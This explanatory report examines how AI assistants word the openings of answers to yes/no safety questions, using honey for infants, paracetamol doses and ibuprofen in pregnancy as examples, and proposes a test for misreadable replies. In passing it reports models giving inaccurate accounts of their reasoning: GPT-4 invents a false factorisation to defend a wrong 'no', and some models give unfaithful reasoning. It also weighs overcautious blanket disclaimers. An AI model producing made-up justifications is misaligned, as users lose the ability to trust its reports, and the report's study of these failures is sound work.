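| Braun | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Gemma 2, Mistral Small | 2024–2025 |
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and seven models with downloadable weights | 2023–2025 |
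| Dubois and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others | 2024–2025 |
| Yun and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and 4, Qwen3, HuatuoGPT-o1 | 2024–2025 |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-3 and Phi-4 | 2023–2025 |
| Huang | Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | 2025–2026 |
| Parikh | 106 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | About four years of releases, up to autumn 2026 |

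Kim and colleagues published their study in September 2026, but they tested only older models with downloadable weights and didn't let them reason before answering. Nobody seems to have repeated Yun and colleagues' medical test on models released in 2026. The results could well differ, because leanings can change a lot between versions. In Huang's yes/no test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored +0.07 and +0.12.

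## Should the answer come before the reasoning?

Someone who reads only the first sentence of a reply needs the answer there, but a model that writes its answer first may not have worked it out yet. The chatbots of 2023 had this problem with every hard question because they did all their reasoning in the reply itself. Most leading models can now reason in separate text before opening the reply with a considered answer. Fast modes, voice assistants and small models often still have to either answer before reasoning or put the answer later in the reply.

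### Errors that snowball

A language model writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on the question and what it has already written. It does about the same amount of computation for each choice, whether the question is easy or hard. A model that opens with "yes" or "no" therefore has to decide the answer in one step, and the rest of the reply has to continue from that word.

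Suppose someone has taken six 500 mg paracetamol tablets since this morning and asks, "Can I take three more today?" The usual adult limit is eight in 24 hours, so the answer is no, but working that out requires adding six and three and comparing the total with eight. A model that writes "Yes" before doing this may then explain that nine tablets is within the limit, because a justification normally follows "Yes".

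Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions that are hard to answer in one step: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a traveller could get from one city to another on the flights listed. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no". On average, ChatGPT was wrong 60% of the time and GPT-4 83%.

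When the models began with a wrong answer, they made up facts to support it. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it doesn't. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own mistakes when checked this way, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. The models often had the information they needed to avoid the error, but they had already given their answer.

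The right answer was "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to every question about senators and flights. A bias towards one word could, on its own, have caused some of the wrong answers. But GPT-4 did badly on all three sets, so such a bias can't be the main explanation.

When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question, both models stopped making errors about senators, and their error rates fell to 10% or less for primes and below 30% for flights. But the answer now came at the end of the reply, where someone who reads only the opening would miss it.

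Zhang and colleagues chose questions that need several steps, and many safety questions don't. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found that writing out the reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and logic, and much less with other subjects. Working through a question adds little when the answer is a single fact that the model has either learned or not, such as whether honey is safe for babies. An early verdict is riskier when the answer depends on a calculation or on several facts, such as how many tablets someone has taken and when.

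### Working first and answering first

A reasoning model writes out its working before it replies, in separate text that the user sees only in summary or not at all. A model that answers at once picks its opening word from P(word | question), the probability of each word given the question, while a reasoning model picks it from P(word | question, working). For the paracetamol question, the working would already contain "six plus three is nine, and the limit is eight", so the reply could safely open with "Don't take three more today."

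Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said on OpenAI's podcast that models should think hard problems through: "Don't start with the answer." A reasoning model can follow this advice and still put the answer at the top of what the user reads, because it can think before it writes the response.

If the hidden working is effective, repeating it in the reply should make little difference to accuracy. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with difficult multiple-choice science questions. Telling OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini to think step by step raised their accuracy by only about three percentage points. The same instruction lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by about the same amount, and the replies took 20% to 80% longer.

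A model that writes out its reasoning first may not base its answer on that reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, yet some answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 7%. The rate was 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on.

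These pairs resemble "Is it safe?" and "Is it dangerous?", although they compared things like sizes and dates. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, and models have improved a lot since. But nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which would keep a reasoning model's hidden reasoning the same, move the verdict from the end of the reply to the beginning, and count errors and misreadings on safety questions.

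### Where the conflict remains

Reasoning takes time, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that the company shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026 because users preferred faster replies. It made another small cut on 3 February. It had also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored it the next day. A parent asking about honey would probably not notice such a change, but someone adding up doses might get a worse answer without any sign that the model had spent less time reasoning.

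At some fast settings, models skip almost all reasoning before they answer, as Claude Sonnet 5 did at low effort in Huang's study. Users see a confident "yes" or "no" at the top of the reply whether or not the model reasoned first.

A company can send difficult questions to a slower model. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to its reasoning models. The company then concluded that an updated version of its quick model, GPT-5 Instant, handled them just as well, and began sending them there for faster replies. A similar router could pick out questions about doses, but it would have to classify "Can I take three more?" as a safety question, which is hard if the tablets came up several messages earlier.

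Voice assistants have even less time. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Stivers and colleagues timed replies to yes/no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about a fifth of a second. An assistant that reasons silently for five seconds will seem to have failed. It could say "Let me add that up" while it works, which listeners are unlikely to mistake for permission. Saying "yes" before reasoning would be much worse, particularly for someone who can't look at a screen. This could affect drivers, since Claude's voice mode works through Apple CarPlay, according to *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's standing instructions for that model in its apps.

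Small models, including those that run on a phone, may have no reasoning mode or may reason poorly. A developer can get some of the benefit of a reasoning mode by having the model write a full draft that ends with the verdict, and then a short reply based on it. The app shows only the short reply. The user waits longer for the first word, but the model writes that word after reasoning through the question.

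Correcting a wrong answer partway through is not a good substitute for opening with the right one. Suppose someone who has taken six tablets asks whether they can safely take three more, and the assistant replies, "Yes. You've had six, so that would make nine, which is over the limit, so no." A careful reader will reach the right answer, but a person who hears only "Yes" may take the tablets.

### OpenAI's rule about direct answers

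OpenAI's Model Spec is the public document that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version says that a model should answer a question directly instead of listing facts, and then give its reasons when appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). For example, it prefers that a model answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris is the capital of France" instead of a short paragraph about the country that mentions Paris near the end.

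OpenAI also ranks a good answer at the start, with or without an explanation after it, above reasoning that leads to a good answer. It ranks both far above a poor answer at the start, so the answer's quality matters far more than its position. In its example, someone asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. The best reply estimates about 100 and then gives the assumptions behind the figure. A reply that works towards the same estimate and states it at the end has only "minor issues". OpenAI rejects an opening estimate of a million, however well the model explains it, and also rejects the estimate of 100 with no explanation.

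The 2025 version made an exception for hard problems when a model had no hidden reasoning. Avoiding errors then took priority over answering directly, and the ideal reply might look like "an inner monologue", including false starts. This exception is consistent with the results of the snowballing experiments. The whole section was a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, which a model may set aside based on context without being asked.

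On 18 August 2026, OpenAI removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" from the Spec. The exception for models without hidden reasoning fits that description very well, although OpenAI's note doesn't identify the passage. The change makes sense for a company whose main models reason, but it is less obviously right for fast modes, where a model may still have to answer before working out the answer.

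A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document had been reorganised around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance and that style should now adapt to people's preferences. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new versions and reports that the sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious are gone.

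The rule about direct answers came immediately after the section on curiosity in the 2025 version, so OpenAI may well have retired it too. The company's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), doesn't list the retired sections, so it's unclear whether the rule survives. Even if it does, ChatGPT may not follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

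OpenAI has also pursued this goal by changing its models. On 10 February 2026 it announced that GPT-5.2 Instant had become better at "placing the most important info upfront" when people ask for advice or instructions, but it gave no figures. The change should help people who stop reading early, but quick models like this one have the least chance to check what they put first. In March, an update to the next Instant model reduced both "caveats" and "overly declarative phrasing". In a safety answer, cutting caveats could remove a condition that someone needs, while less declarative phrasing could make it clearer that a verdict is uncertain.

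### Anthropic and Google

The 9 November 2026 version of Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 5 tells it to keep disclaimers and caveats brief, spend most of the reply on the main answer, and try to address even an ambiguous question before asking for clarification. These instructions cover only Opus 5 in Anthropic's own apps, and the company has released newer models.

Anthropic makes an exception to answering first for children's medicines. If someone says that an over-the-counter medicine is for a child but gives neither age nor weight, Claude should ask for both. If it can't find the product's label, it shouldn't give a dose from memory. Anthropic's reason is that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. Asking first is also better than answering quickly here because no single dose is right for every child.

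Claude may also decline to give a one-word answer when someone asks for a simple yes or no on a complex or contested issue. It can instead answer at more length and explain why. Anthropic gives this permission in its instructions on moral and political questions. Nobody disputes that babies shouldn't have honey, so the permission doesn't obviously apply to the parent's question.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the values the company wants the model to have. Under it, Claude should interpret what people want neither too literally nor too liberally, which is a good reason to look past the exact wording of a question. The constitution's rule against deception is a weaker reason, because it covers technically true statements that Claude deliberately uses to create a false impression. The "Yes" that confirms honey is dangerous is technically true and can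 leave a parent with a false impression, but a misreadable reply usually misleads by accident.

Google's nearest equivalent is a much shorter set of policy guidelines for its Gemini app. They list material Gemini shouldn't produce, including factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health or safety. That includes a wrong yes or no, but the guidelines don't cover where in the reply the correct answer should go.

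### The case against answering first

The main objection to putting the answer first is that the conditions can come too late. Hidden reasoning helps only if it changes the opening, because a model can work out every exception correctly and still put the important one in its fourth sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5's "Yes" to the question about ibuprofen was a problem because the right answer depended on who was asking.

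OpenAI's ranking puts "explanation" after the answer, but explanations contain both reasons and conditions. Readers will still do the right thing if they miss a reason, such as the spores in honey, but may not if they miss a condition, such as "unless you take blood thinners". So reasons can come later, but a condition that would change what many readers do should go with the answer. Plain-language guides recommend this when the condition is short.

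Another objection is that an early verdict sounds too certain. "No" looks the same whether it rests on decades of evidence or on a guess, and the explanation that follows can make it seem even more certain. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

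An opening can express doubt, however. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

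The risk of making readers overconfident is a good reason to put the uncertainty beside the verdict, but not to put all the reasoning first. If a reply begins with three sentences of background, a hurried reader may stop before learning whether something is safe. The assistant should also express doubt only when the doubt is real. Opening an answer about giving honey to a baby under one with "I'm not sure" would weaken advice that health authorities give plainly.

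Putting the reasoning first has one advantage for people who read to the end. They can check the steps before they see the conclusion, and might notice that the assistant has miscounted the tablets they've taken. An answer-first reply can keep most of that benefit by including the count in its first sentence, as in "Don't take three more today, because you've already had six and the limit is eight."

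### No published rule on "safe" and "dangerous"

None of these passages covers cases where "yes" confirms a danger. OpenAI uses "Paris is the capital of France" to show directness, and the sentence only happens to make sense without the question. Neither that example nor the one about piano tuners involves a yes/no question, so a model could follow the rule and still answer "Is honey dangerous for her?" with just "Yes".

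In a passage of the October 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns more broadly against a model that "follows instructions only literally". A developer could reasonably argue that a bare "Yes" is too literal for a parent who wants to know what to feed her baby. That would be an interpretation, though, because OpenAI doesn't apply the principle to polarity there.

Anthropic instructs Claude generally not to quote or paraphrase the user's message, because doing so can seem rude. Applied strictly, this instruction could make the opening worse, because a model might answer only "Yes" to avoid "Yes, honey is dangerous for her", which repeats the parent's question almost word for word. "Don't give her honey until she turns one" avoids the repetition by telling the parent what to do.

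## How should the first sentence be worded?

No company has published a rule for questions about safety and danger, so it helps to compare several openings for the same question. Suppose the parent of the ten-month-old asks, "Is honey safe for her?" The table lists five possible openings. For each one, it gives what a reader who hasn't seen the question, or has forgotten its wording, might conclude after one word, five words and the whole first sentence. These conclusions are inferences from the words, since nobody seems to have tested the openings on real readers.

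| Opening | After one word | After five words | After the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No. Honey can carry spores that cause botulism." | "No": unclear | "No. Honey can carry spores": honey is probably bad for her | "No": unclear, because the first sentence is only one word |
| "No, honey isn't safe for her yet." | "No": unclear | "No, honey isn't safe for": don't give it | Don't give it, but for how long? |
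| "Honey isn't safe for babies under 12 months." | "Honey": nothing yet | "Honey isn't safe for babies": don't give it | Don't give it until she's 12 months old |
| "Wait until she is 12 months old." | "Wait": hold off, but from what? | "Wait until she is 12": hold off, perhaps for 11 years | Hold off for two months, but from what? |
| "How old is she now?" | "How": nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

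If the parent asks "Is honey dangerous for her?" instead, the first two openings have to begin with "Yes". Anyone who takes the "Yes" in "Yes, honey is dangerous for her" as permission will notice the mistake only if they keep reading. The third and fourth openings can stay as they are.

"Honey isn't safe for babies under 12 months" does best in the table. It is a *full-sentence answer*, which states the action or the danger itself, so a reader can understand it without the question. Its weakness is that "isn't" is as easy to miss as the "not" on a drug label. The instruction to wait doesn't mention honey, and a reader who sees only its first five words could mistake 12 months for 12 years.

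Cutting an answer short does the most harm when the remaining words sound complete. A reader can stop at "Yes" and think they have the answer, but not at "Honey" or "How". This also applies to "Do not give her honey", the form that GOV.UK prefers to "Don't". "Do" alone suggests the opposite of the advice, but few people would stop there because it sounds unfinished.

Health agencies word their advice about honey for babies differently. CDC's *Foods and Drinks to Avoid or Limit* explains the risk of botulism before telling parents, "Do not give your child honey before 12 months." That order works under the heading "Foods to avoid or limit", but an assistant's reply usually has no heading to give the verdict first. The NHS begins with "Honey should be completely avoided until your baby is 12 months old" and mentions the bacteria afterwards. A reader who stops after the first five words still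 gets the advice, and the sentence has no "not" that they could overlook.

An assistant could combine the best features of these openings by saying "Don't give her honey until she's 12 months old" or "Keep honey away from her until she's 12 months old." The first makes more sense if it is cut off after one or two words, and the second is safer if the reader skips a small word. Choosing between them would require testing both.

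### A procedure for wording the opening

The comparison suggests six steps. Some rest partly on experiments, but no study has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work out what the person is deciding to do | Give honey, or get help for a baby who has eaten some | Inferred |
| 2. State the advice for that action, and name the thing | "Don't give her honey" | Partly tested: patients understood short, concrete medicine labels best |
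| 3. Use "yes" or "no" only if nobody could take it the wrong way | "No" suits "Is it safe?" but not "It isn't safe, right?" | Partly tested: experiments show the ambiguity, but not that this rule prevents mistakes |
| 4. Put the deciding condition in the same sentence | "until she's 12 months old" | Inferred from writing guides and aviation rules |
| 5. Give the main reason next | "Honey can cause botulism in babies" | Inferred |
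| 6. In an emergency, put the urgent step before everything else | "Call an ambulance now" | Inferred |

Two people can ask the same question while deciding different things. "Is honey dangerous for her?" could come from a parent deciding whether to give her some or from one whose daughter has just eaten a spoonful. "Don't give her honey" is little use to the second parent, who wants to know whether to get help. Based on the California Department of Public Health's advice about a single exposure, an assistant could tell that parent, "She doesn't usually need treatment after one taste, but call her doctor straight away if she becomes weak or has trouble feeding." If the assistant can't tell which parent is asking, it can first advise against giving her honey, then explain what to do if she has already eaten some.

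For the third step, "yes" or "no" has to pass two checks. First, the word must have only one meaning, which rules out both words after "It isn't safe, right?" Second, it must match the advice, with "yes" for going ahead and "no" for holding off. "Yes" fails the second check after "Is honey dangerous for her?" because the advice is to hold off, while "no" passes both after "Is honey safe for her?" Even if the word passes both checks, the claim should follow in the same sentence so that people who haven't seen the question can understand the answer.

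In an emergency, the first sentence should tell the user what to do. If someone writes, "My friend is having a seizure, his first ever. Is that dangerous?", "Call an ambulance now" is a better opening than "Yes" because it answers the question and also gets help on the way. "Don't hold him down" can come next. An explanation of why first seizures need attention can wait until someone has made the call.

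### Ibuprofen in pregnancy

"It depends" is a true answer to many safety questions, but an assistant that opens with it gives the reader almost no information. For example, the answer to "Can I take ibuprofen while I'm pregnant?" does depend, because the advice changes during pregnancy.

In *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)*, a June 2023 notice, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, advises pregnant women to avoid these painkillers, which include ibuprofen, from week 20 unless a health professional advises otherwise. After week 28, it advises them not to take the drugs at all. NSAIDs can affect the baby's kidneys, narrow a blood vessel in its heart and delay labour. In the United States, the FDA (2020) also tells women to avoid them from 20 weeks unless a health professional advises otherwise, and tells doctors to avoid prescribing them after 30 weeks.

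The advice for earlier pregnancy is less strict but still discourages ibuprofen. The NHS doesn't usually recommend it at any stage of pregnancy unless a doctor prescribes it, though it says up to three days' use may be OK, depending on the stage and the reason (*Pregnancy, breastfeeding and fertility while taking or using ibuprofen*). That page is overdue for review, but newer advice agrees with it. In December 2025, SIGN, which produces clinical guidelines for Scotland, repeated the MHRA's advice that paracetamol is the first choice in pregnancy and that patients shouldn't swap it for ibuprofen.

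"It depends how many weeks pregnant you are" is better than "It depends" because it names the deciding fact, but the reader still doesn't know what to do. "From 20 weeks, don't take ibuprofen unless your doctor advises it" also includes the action to take. However, someone who is 12 weeks pregnant could think it means she can use ibuprofen freely until week 20.

If a pregnant woman hasn't said how far along she is, a better opening would be "Take paracetamol instead of ibuprofen, especially from 20 weeks, unless your doctor has advised otherwise." The first five words are right for nearly everyone who asks, and the rest covers the stage of pregnancy and the exception for a doctor's advice. The assistant can then explain ibuprofen's risk to the baby's kidneys and heart, and ask how many weeks pregnant she is. For an American reader, the sentence should use "acetaminophen", the usual US name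 for paracetamol.

If a pregnant user has already said how far along she is, the reply can start with that, as in "At 32 weeks, don't take ibuprofen. Take paracetamol instead." British and American advice is the same at that stage, so the assistant doesn't need to know which country she is in.

The first sentence should mention the exception for low-dose aspirin, because some pregnant women take it on a doctor's instructions. Aspirin is an anti-inflammatory, and the FDA accepts this use at any stage of pregnancy. An answer that opens with "Avoid all anti-inflammatories while you're pregnant" could lead one of these women to stop a medicine her doctor wants her to take.

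### "Probably", "possible" and "unlikely"

The first sentence can state the advice plainly even when the assistant is unsure about the risk, and the next sentence can explain what researchers don't know. For example, *Beyond associations* (Man and Yuen, 2026) discusses new evidence on whether taking drugs such as ibuprofen in the first three months of pregnancy is linked to birth defects, and warns that findings are hard to interpret across studies. Someone eight weeks pregnant can take paracetamol instead, without waiting for researchers to settle the question.

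Sometimes the assistant is unsure of the advice itself and has to convey how likely something is. Words such as "likely" convey this poorly because models and people attach different numbers to them. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) describes research that Kejriwal and his colleagues published in *NPJ Complexity*. In the article's example, a model uses "likely" for an 80% chance and a reader takes it to mean about 65%.

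*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024, preprint) compared the probabilities that models and 123 survey respondents assigned to 17 words and phrases. GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's typical estimate was 15 percentage points away from people's for "likely" and 10 points away for "unlikely", but it matched theirs for "almost certain" and "about even".

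Newer models interpret probability words more like people do, but still differ. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate 11 probability expressions from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. Models matched people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but generally gave higher numbers for the expressions in between. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people. "Possible" is a particularly bad word for a safety answer because people also disagree about it, with some putting it near 0 and others near 50.

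If a model means a higher chance by "unlikely" than its reader does, "Side effects are unlikely" will sound more reassuring than it should. Petridis and colleagues give this example but didn't test it. They asked models to interpret single words, without checking which words the models choose in real answers or how readers react. The averages for people also come from decades-old studies, so some of the gap between models and people could reflect changes in how people use the words.

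Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models are consistent when they translate between numbers and words. They gave each model a number, asked it for a matching word, and then asked it separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than if they had answered "50" every time. Readers may therefore learn very little from the word "probably" in an answer from a model that small.

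A probability word can be misread in the same way as a bare "yes". If someone asks "Is it dangerous?" but is thinking "Can I have it?", "Probably" sounds like cautious permission. The answer "Don't eat it, because it has probably gone off" keeps the doubt but applies it only to the reason.

When a reliable number exists, it is clearer than a word like "possible". In a study that the MHRA cites, doctors found low amniotic fluid in 41 of 1,092 pregnancies (3.8%) in which the mother took these painkillers during the second or third trimester, compared with 29 of 1,154 (2.5%) in which she took them during the first. A 3.8% risk can fairly be called "possible" or "unlikely", but many readers would take "possible" to mean a much higher risk. "About 4 in 100" avoids that, as long as it comes after the advice. The FDA says it can't determine how likely these side effects are in general, so an assistant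 shouldn't present the 3.8% as any one woman's risk.

### Repeating the question back

A voice assistant could make "yes" clearer by repeating the question first, as in "You asked whether honey is dangerous for her. Yes." The closest test is a randomised experiment in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), which also tested a disclaimer.

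Each of the 32 participants read four questions about medicines aloud to four simulated assistants, which a researcher controlled behind the scenes. One question was whether Chinese ginseng root is safe for someone taking Coumadin, a blood thinner. The assistant repeated each question, either correctly or in a garbled form based on Siri's real mistakes, then gave advice that clinicians had judged harmful in that situation. In half the trials, it added that its information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. Participants then said what they would do.

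| What participants said they would do | Question repeated correctly (64 trials) | Question garbled (64 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 33 | 21 |
| Look for more information | 17 | 26 |

Hearing an assistant garble their question when repeating it made people more careful, which is useful when the assistant has misheard. But more people accepted harmful advice when the assistant repeated the question correctly. The correct repetition apparently assured them that the assistant had understood (one participant said the trust "comes right there"), but an assistant can hear a question correctly and still answer it wrongly.

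This experiment can't show whether repeating the question is better than going straight to the answer, because the assistant repeated it every time. The participants also read from a script and described what they would do instead of doing it. The study was small, so the difference between 33 and 21 might be smaller if it were run again.

When an assistant repeats a question before answering it, the user may also mistake part of the question for the answer. In an interview after the experiment, one participant recalled that an assistant had answered her question "by saying that it was safe to take". None of the four pieces of advice called anything safe. The word "safe" appeared only when the assistant repeated two of the questions, including the one about ginseng. She may have inferred from the advice that it was safe, but she may also have remembered part of the question as the answer.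 A listener who catches only the end of "You wanted to know if ginseng root is safe to take" could make the same mistake.

It is better to open a safety answer by stating the claim than by repeating the question. "Ginseng isn't safe with Coumadin" contains the advice, and nobody can mistake it for a question. It's also quicker, since the correct repetition of the ginseng question was 19 words long and takes seven or eight seconds to say, all before the listener hears any advice.

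The disclaimer had a clearer effect. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials that included it and 4 of the 64 that didn't. But the disclaimer came at the end of the answer. These participants had agreed to listen to the end, while someone who interrupts a voice assistant would miss it. A specific instruction such as "Ask your pharmacist before you take ginseng with Coumadin" would put the same advice in the opening, but it hasn't been tested against the disclaimer.

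### Is a plain "yes" good enough?

An assistant that never said "yes" or "no" would sound evasive, and participants in the experiments on bare answers had little difficulty when the question was positive. The procedure therefore keeps "yes" for positive questions. The NHS says that people can take ibuprofen while breastfeeding, so a natural answer is "Yes, you can take ibuprofen while breastfeeding." The answer includes "while breastfeeding" because a pregnant friend who saw only "Yes, you can take ibuprofen" would get the wrong advice.

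Restating the claim adds fewer words than it seems to. "Don't give her honey until she's 12 months old" is eight words longer than "No", but the assistant would have to mention the age limit anyway, so the full sentence only puts it first. Restating becomes tiresome when someone asks about ten foods in a row. A list that names each food beside its advice would then be shorter than ten sentences and clearer than a column of "yes" and "no".

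### Warnings people learn to ignore

If every answer opens with a danger, people may become too cautious or stop paying attention. Too much caution can do harm. SIGN points out, for example, that untreated pain and fever can put an unborn baby at risk. A pregnant woman who reads "Painkillers can harm your baby" may put up with a fever, whereas "Take paracetamol instead of ibuprofen" gives her a way to treat it.

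The best evidence on ignored warnings comes from medical staff. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners whose software showed them more than a million reminders about recommended care (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

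Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no steady fall over time in how often clinicians accepted them. This suggests that the number of warnings and their repetition matter more than how long people have been seeing them. The study was observational, though, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

Too many messages can also make each one harder to remember. *Public health communications and alert fatigue* found that each extra message per week cut health care providers' odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also described quickly dismissing alerts unrelated to their reason for opening a patient's record.

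A doctor who opens a record hasn't asked for a reminder, but a parent who asks an assistant about honey wants to know whether to give it to their child. Users are therefore likely to start ignoring a general disclaimer beneath every reply sooner than advice that answers their question. Some of Bickmore and colleagues' participants described the disclaimer as a stock phrase that would appear whatever they asked, and expected to stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time.

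Moving a general disclaimer to the top may not help. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer above the text, a disclaimer below it in small or bold type, or no disclaimer. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Some took a disclaimer on AI information as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more. But this is weak evidence, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, almost the same as everyone else, so some of them must have misunderstood the question.

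These results support giving warnings that people can act on and leaving out warnings that would fit any answer. For example, an assistant should keep "Don't give her honey until she's 12 months old" however often parents ask, but "AI can make mistakes, so consult a professional" adds little to that warning.

### When to ask first

An assistant should ask a clarifying question before answering when no single piece of advice is safe for everyone, as with the dose of a child's medicine. If a parent asks whether their daughter can have honey but doesn't mention her age, the assistant doesn't need to ask, because "If she's under 12 months, don't give her honey" covers the danger without making the parent wait.

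Bickmore and colleagues suggest studying assistants that, before giving medical advice, ask why the person wants it and what they plan to do with it. These questions would help with the first step of the procedure, since they would distinguish a parent who hasn't given the honey yet from one whose daughter has already eaten some. If the baby has gone limp, the assistant should instead open with "Call an ambulance now" and ask about the honey while the parent is dialling.

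## How can misreadable replies be found and counted?

In an *opening-only test*, a developer shows people only the opening of a reply and asks what they would do, to find out whether the opening misleads them. Nobody seems to have published such a test for yes/no safety questions, so the version below is a proposal, based partly on experiments that used similar methods for other purposes.

### Running an opening-only test

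1. Write a set of safety questions and have at least two experts agree on the right action for each. For honey and a ten-month-old, the right action is not to give it.
2. Word each question several ways, including a framing pair ("Is it safe?" and "Is it dangerous?") and a negative version ("It isn't safe, right?").
3. Put every version to the assistant several times, each time in a new conversation. Experts then read the full replies and set aside any that give wrong advice, because a misreadable reply is correct as a whole.
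4. Cut the remaining replies at fixed points, such as after the first word and after the fifth, and keep a full copy of each.
5. Show each reader one of these versions and ask what they would do. They can choose to go ahead, to hold off or "I can't tell".
6. Compare each choice with the action the experts agreed on, and count wrong actions separately from "I can't tell".

The last step matters because the two results mean different things. Someone who sees only "Honey" should choose "I can't tell", and in real life would probably read on, but someone who sees "Yes" might act on it without reading further. Without the third choice, readers of "Honey" would have to guess, and if half of them guessed wrong, a harmless opening would look as bad as a misleading one. But "I can't tell" can still be harmful when it causes a delay in an emergency, such as a seizure.

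Many parents already know about honey and would choose correctly however the reply opened. Researchers can address this by asking about an invented food, or by asking a separate group who haven't seen any reply what they would do. They also need plenty of questions where the right action is to go ahead, because otherwise a reader who always holds off would get a perfect score.

Some readers should see the question with the reply and others only the reply, since a partner who picks up the phone may not see the question. No reader should see two wordings of the same question, because the reply to the first would reveal the answer to the second.

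The test may make people more cautious than they are at home, and this weakness is hard to remove. A reader who sees "Yes" followed by a blank space knows that something is missing, whereas a parent who glances at "Yes" and puts the phone down thinks they have finished. For voice assistants, researchers could instead let people interrupt a full reply whenever they like and then ask them what they would do.

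The closest published design is in *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a trivia question and the start of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer itself. They then chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They gained points for relying on a correct answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one and scored nothing for looking it up, so they had a reason not to guess.

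*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reprints the results for five school and university subjects. People relied on the agent 83–90% of the time after confident wording, 50–60% after moderately confident wording and 6–15% after doubtful wording. A few opening words can evidently change what people decide, and this kind of test can detect the change. But the experiment varied how confident the agent sounded, not whether "yes" meant go ahead or hold off, and it used trivia questions, where a wrong answer does no harm.

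### Calculating a misreading rate

The test gives the chance of a wrong action at each stopping point. To estimate how often people would misread the reply in everyday use, a developer also needs to know how many readers stop at each point:

misreading rate = sum over stopping points of (share of readers who stop there) × (chance that they then choose the wrong action)

The table shows this calculation for two replies to "Is honey dangerous for her?" One begins "Yes. Honey can carry spores" and the other begins "Don't give her honey". All the numbers are invented.

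| Where readers stop | Share of readers | Wrong action after "Yes. Honey can…" | Wrong action after "Don't give her honey…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one word | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| After five words | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| At the end | 70% | 1% | 1% |
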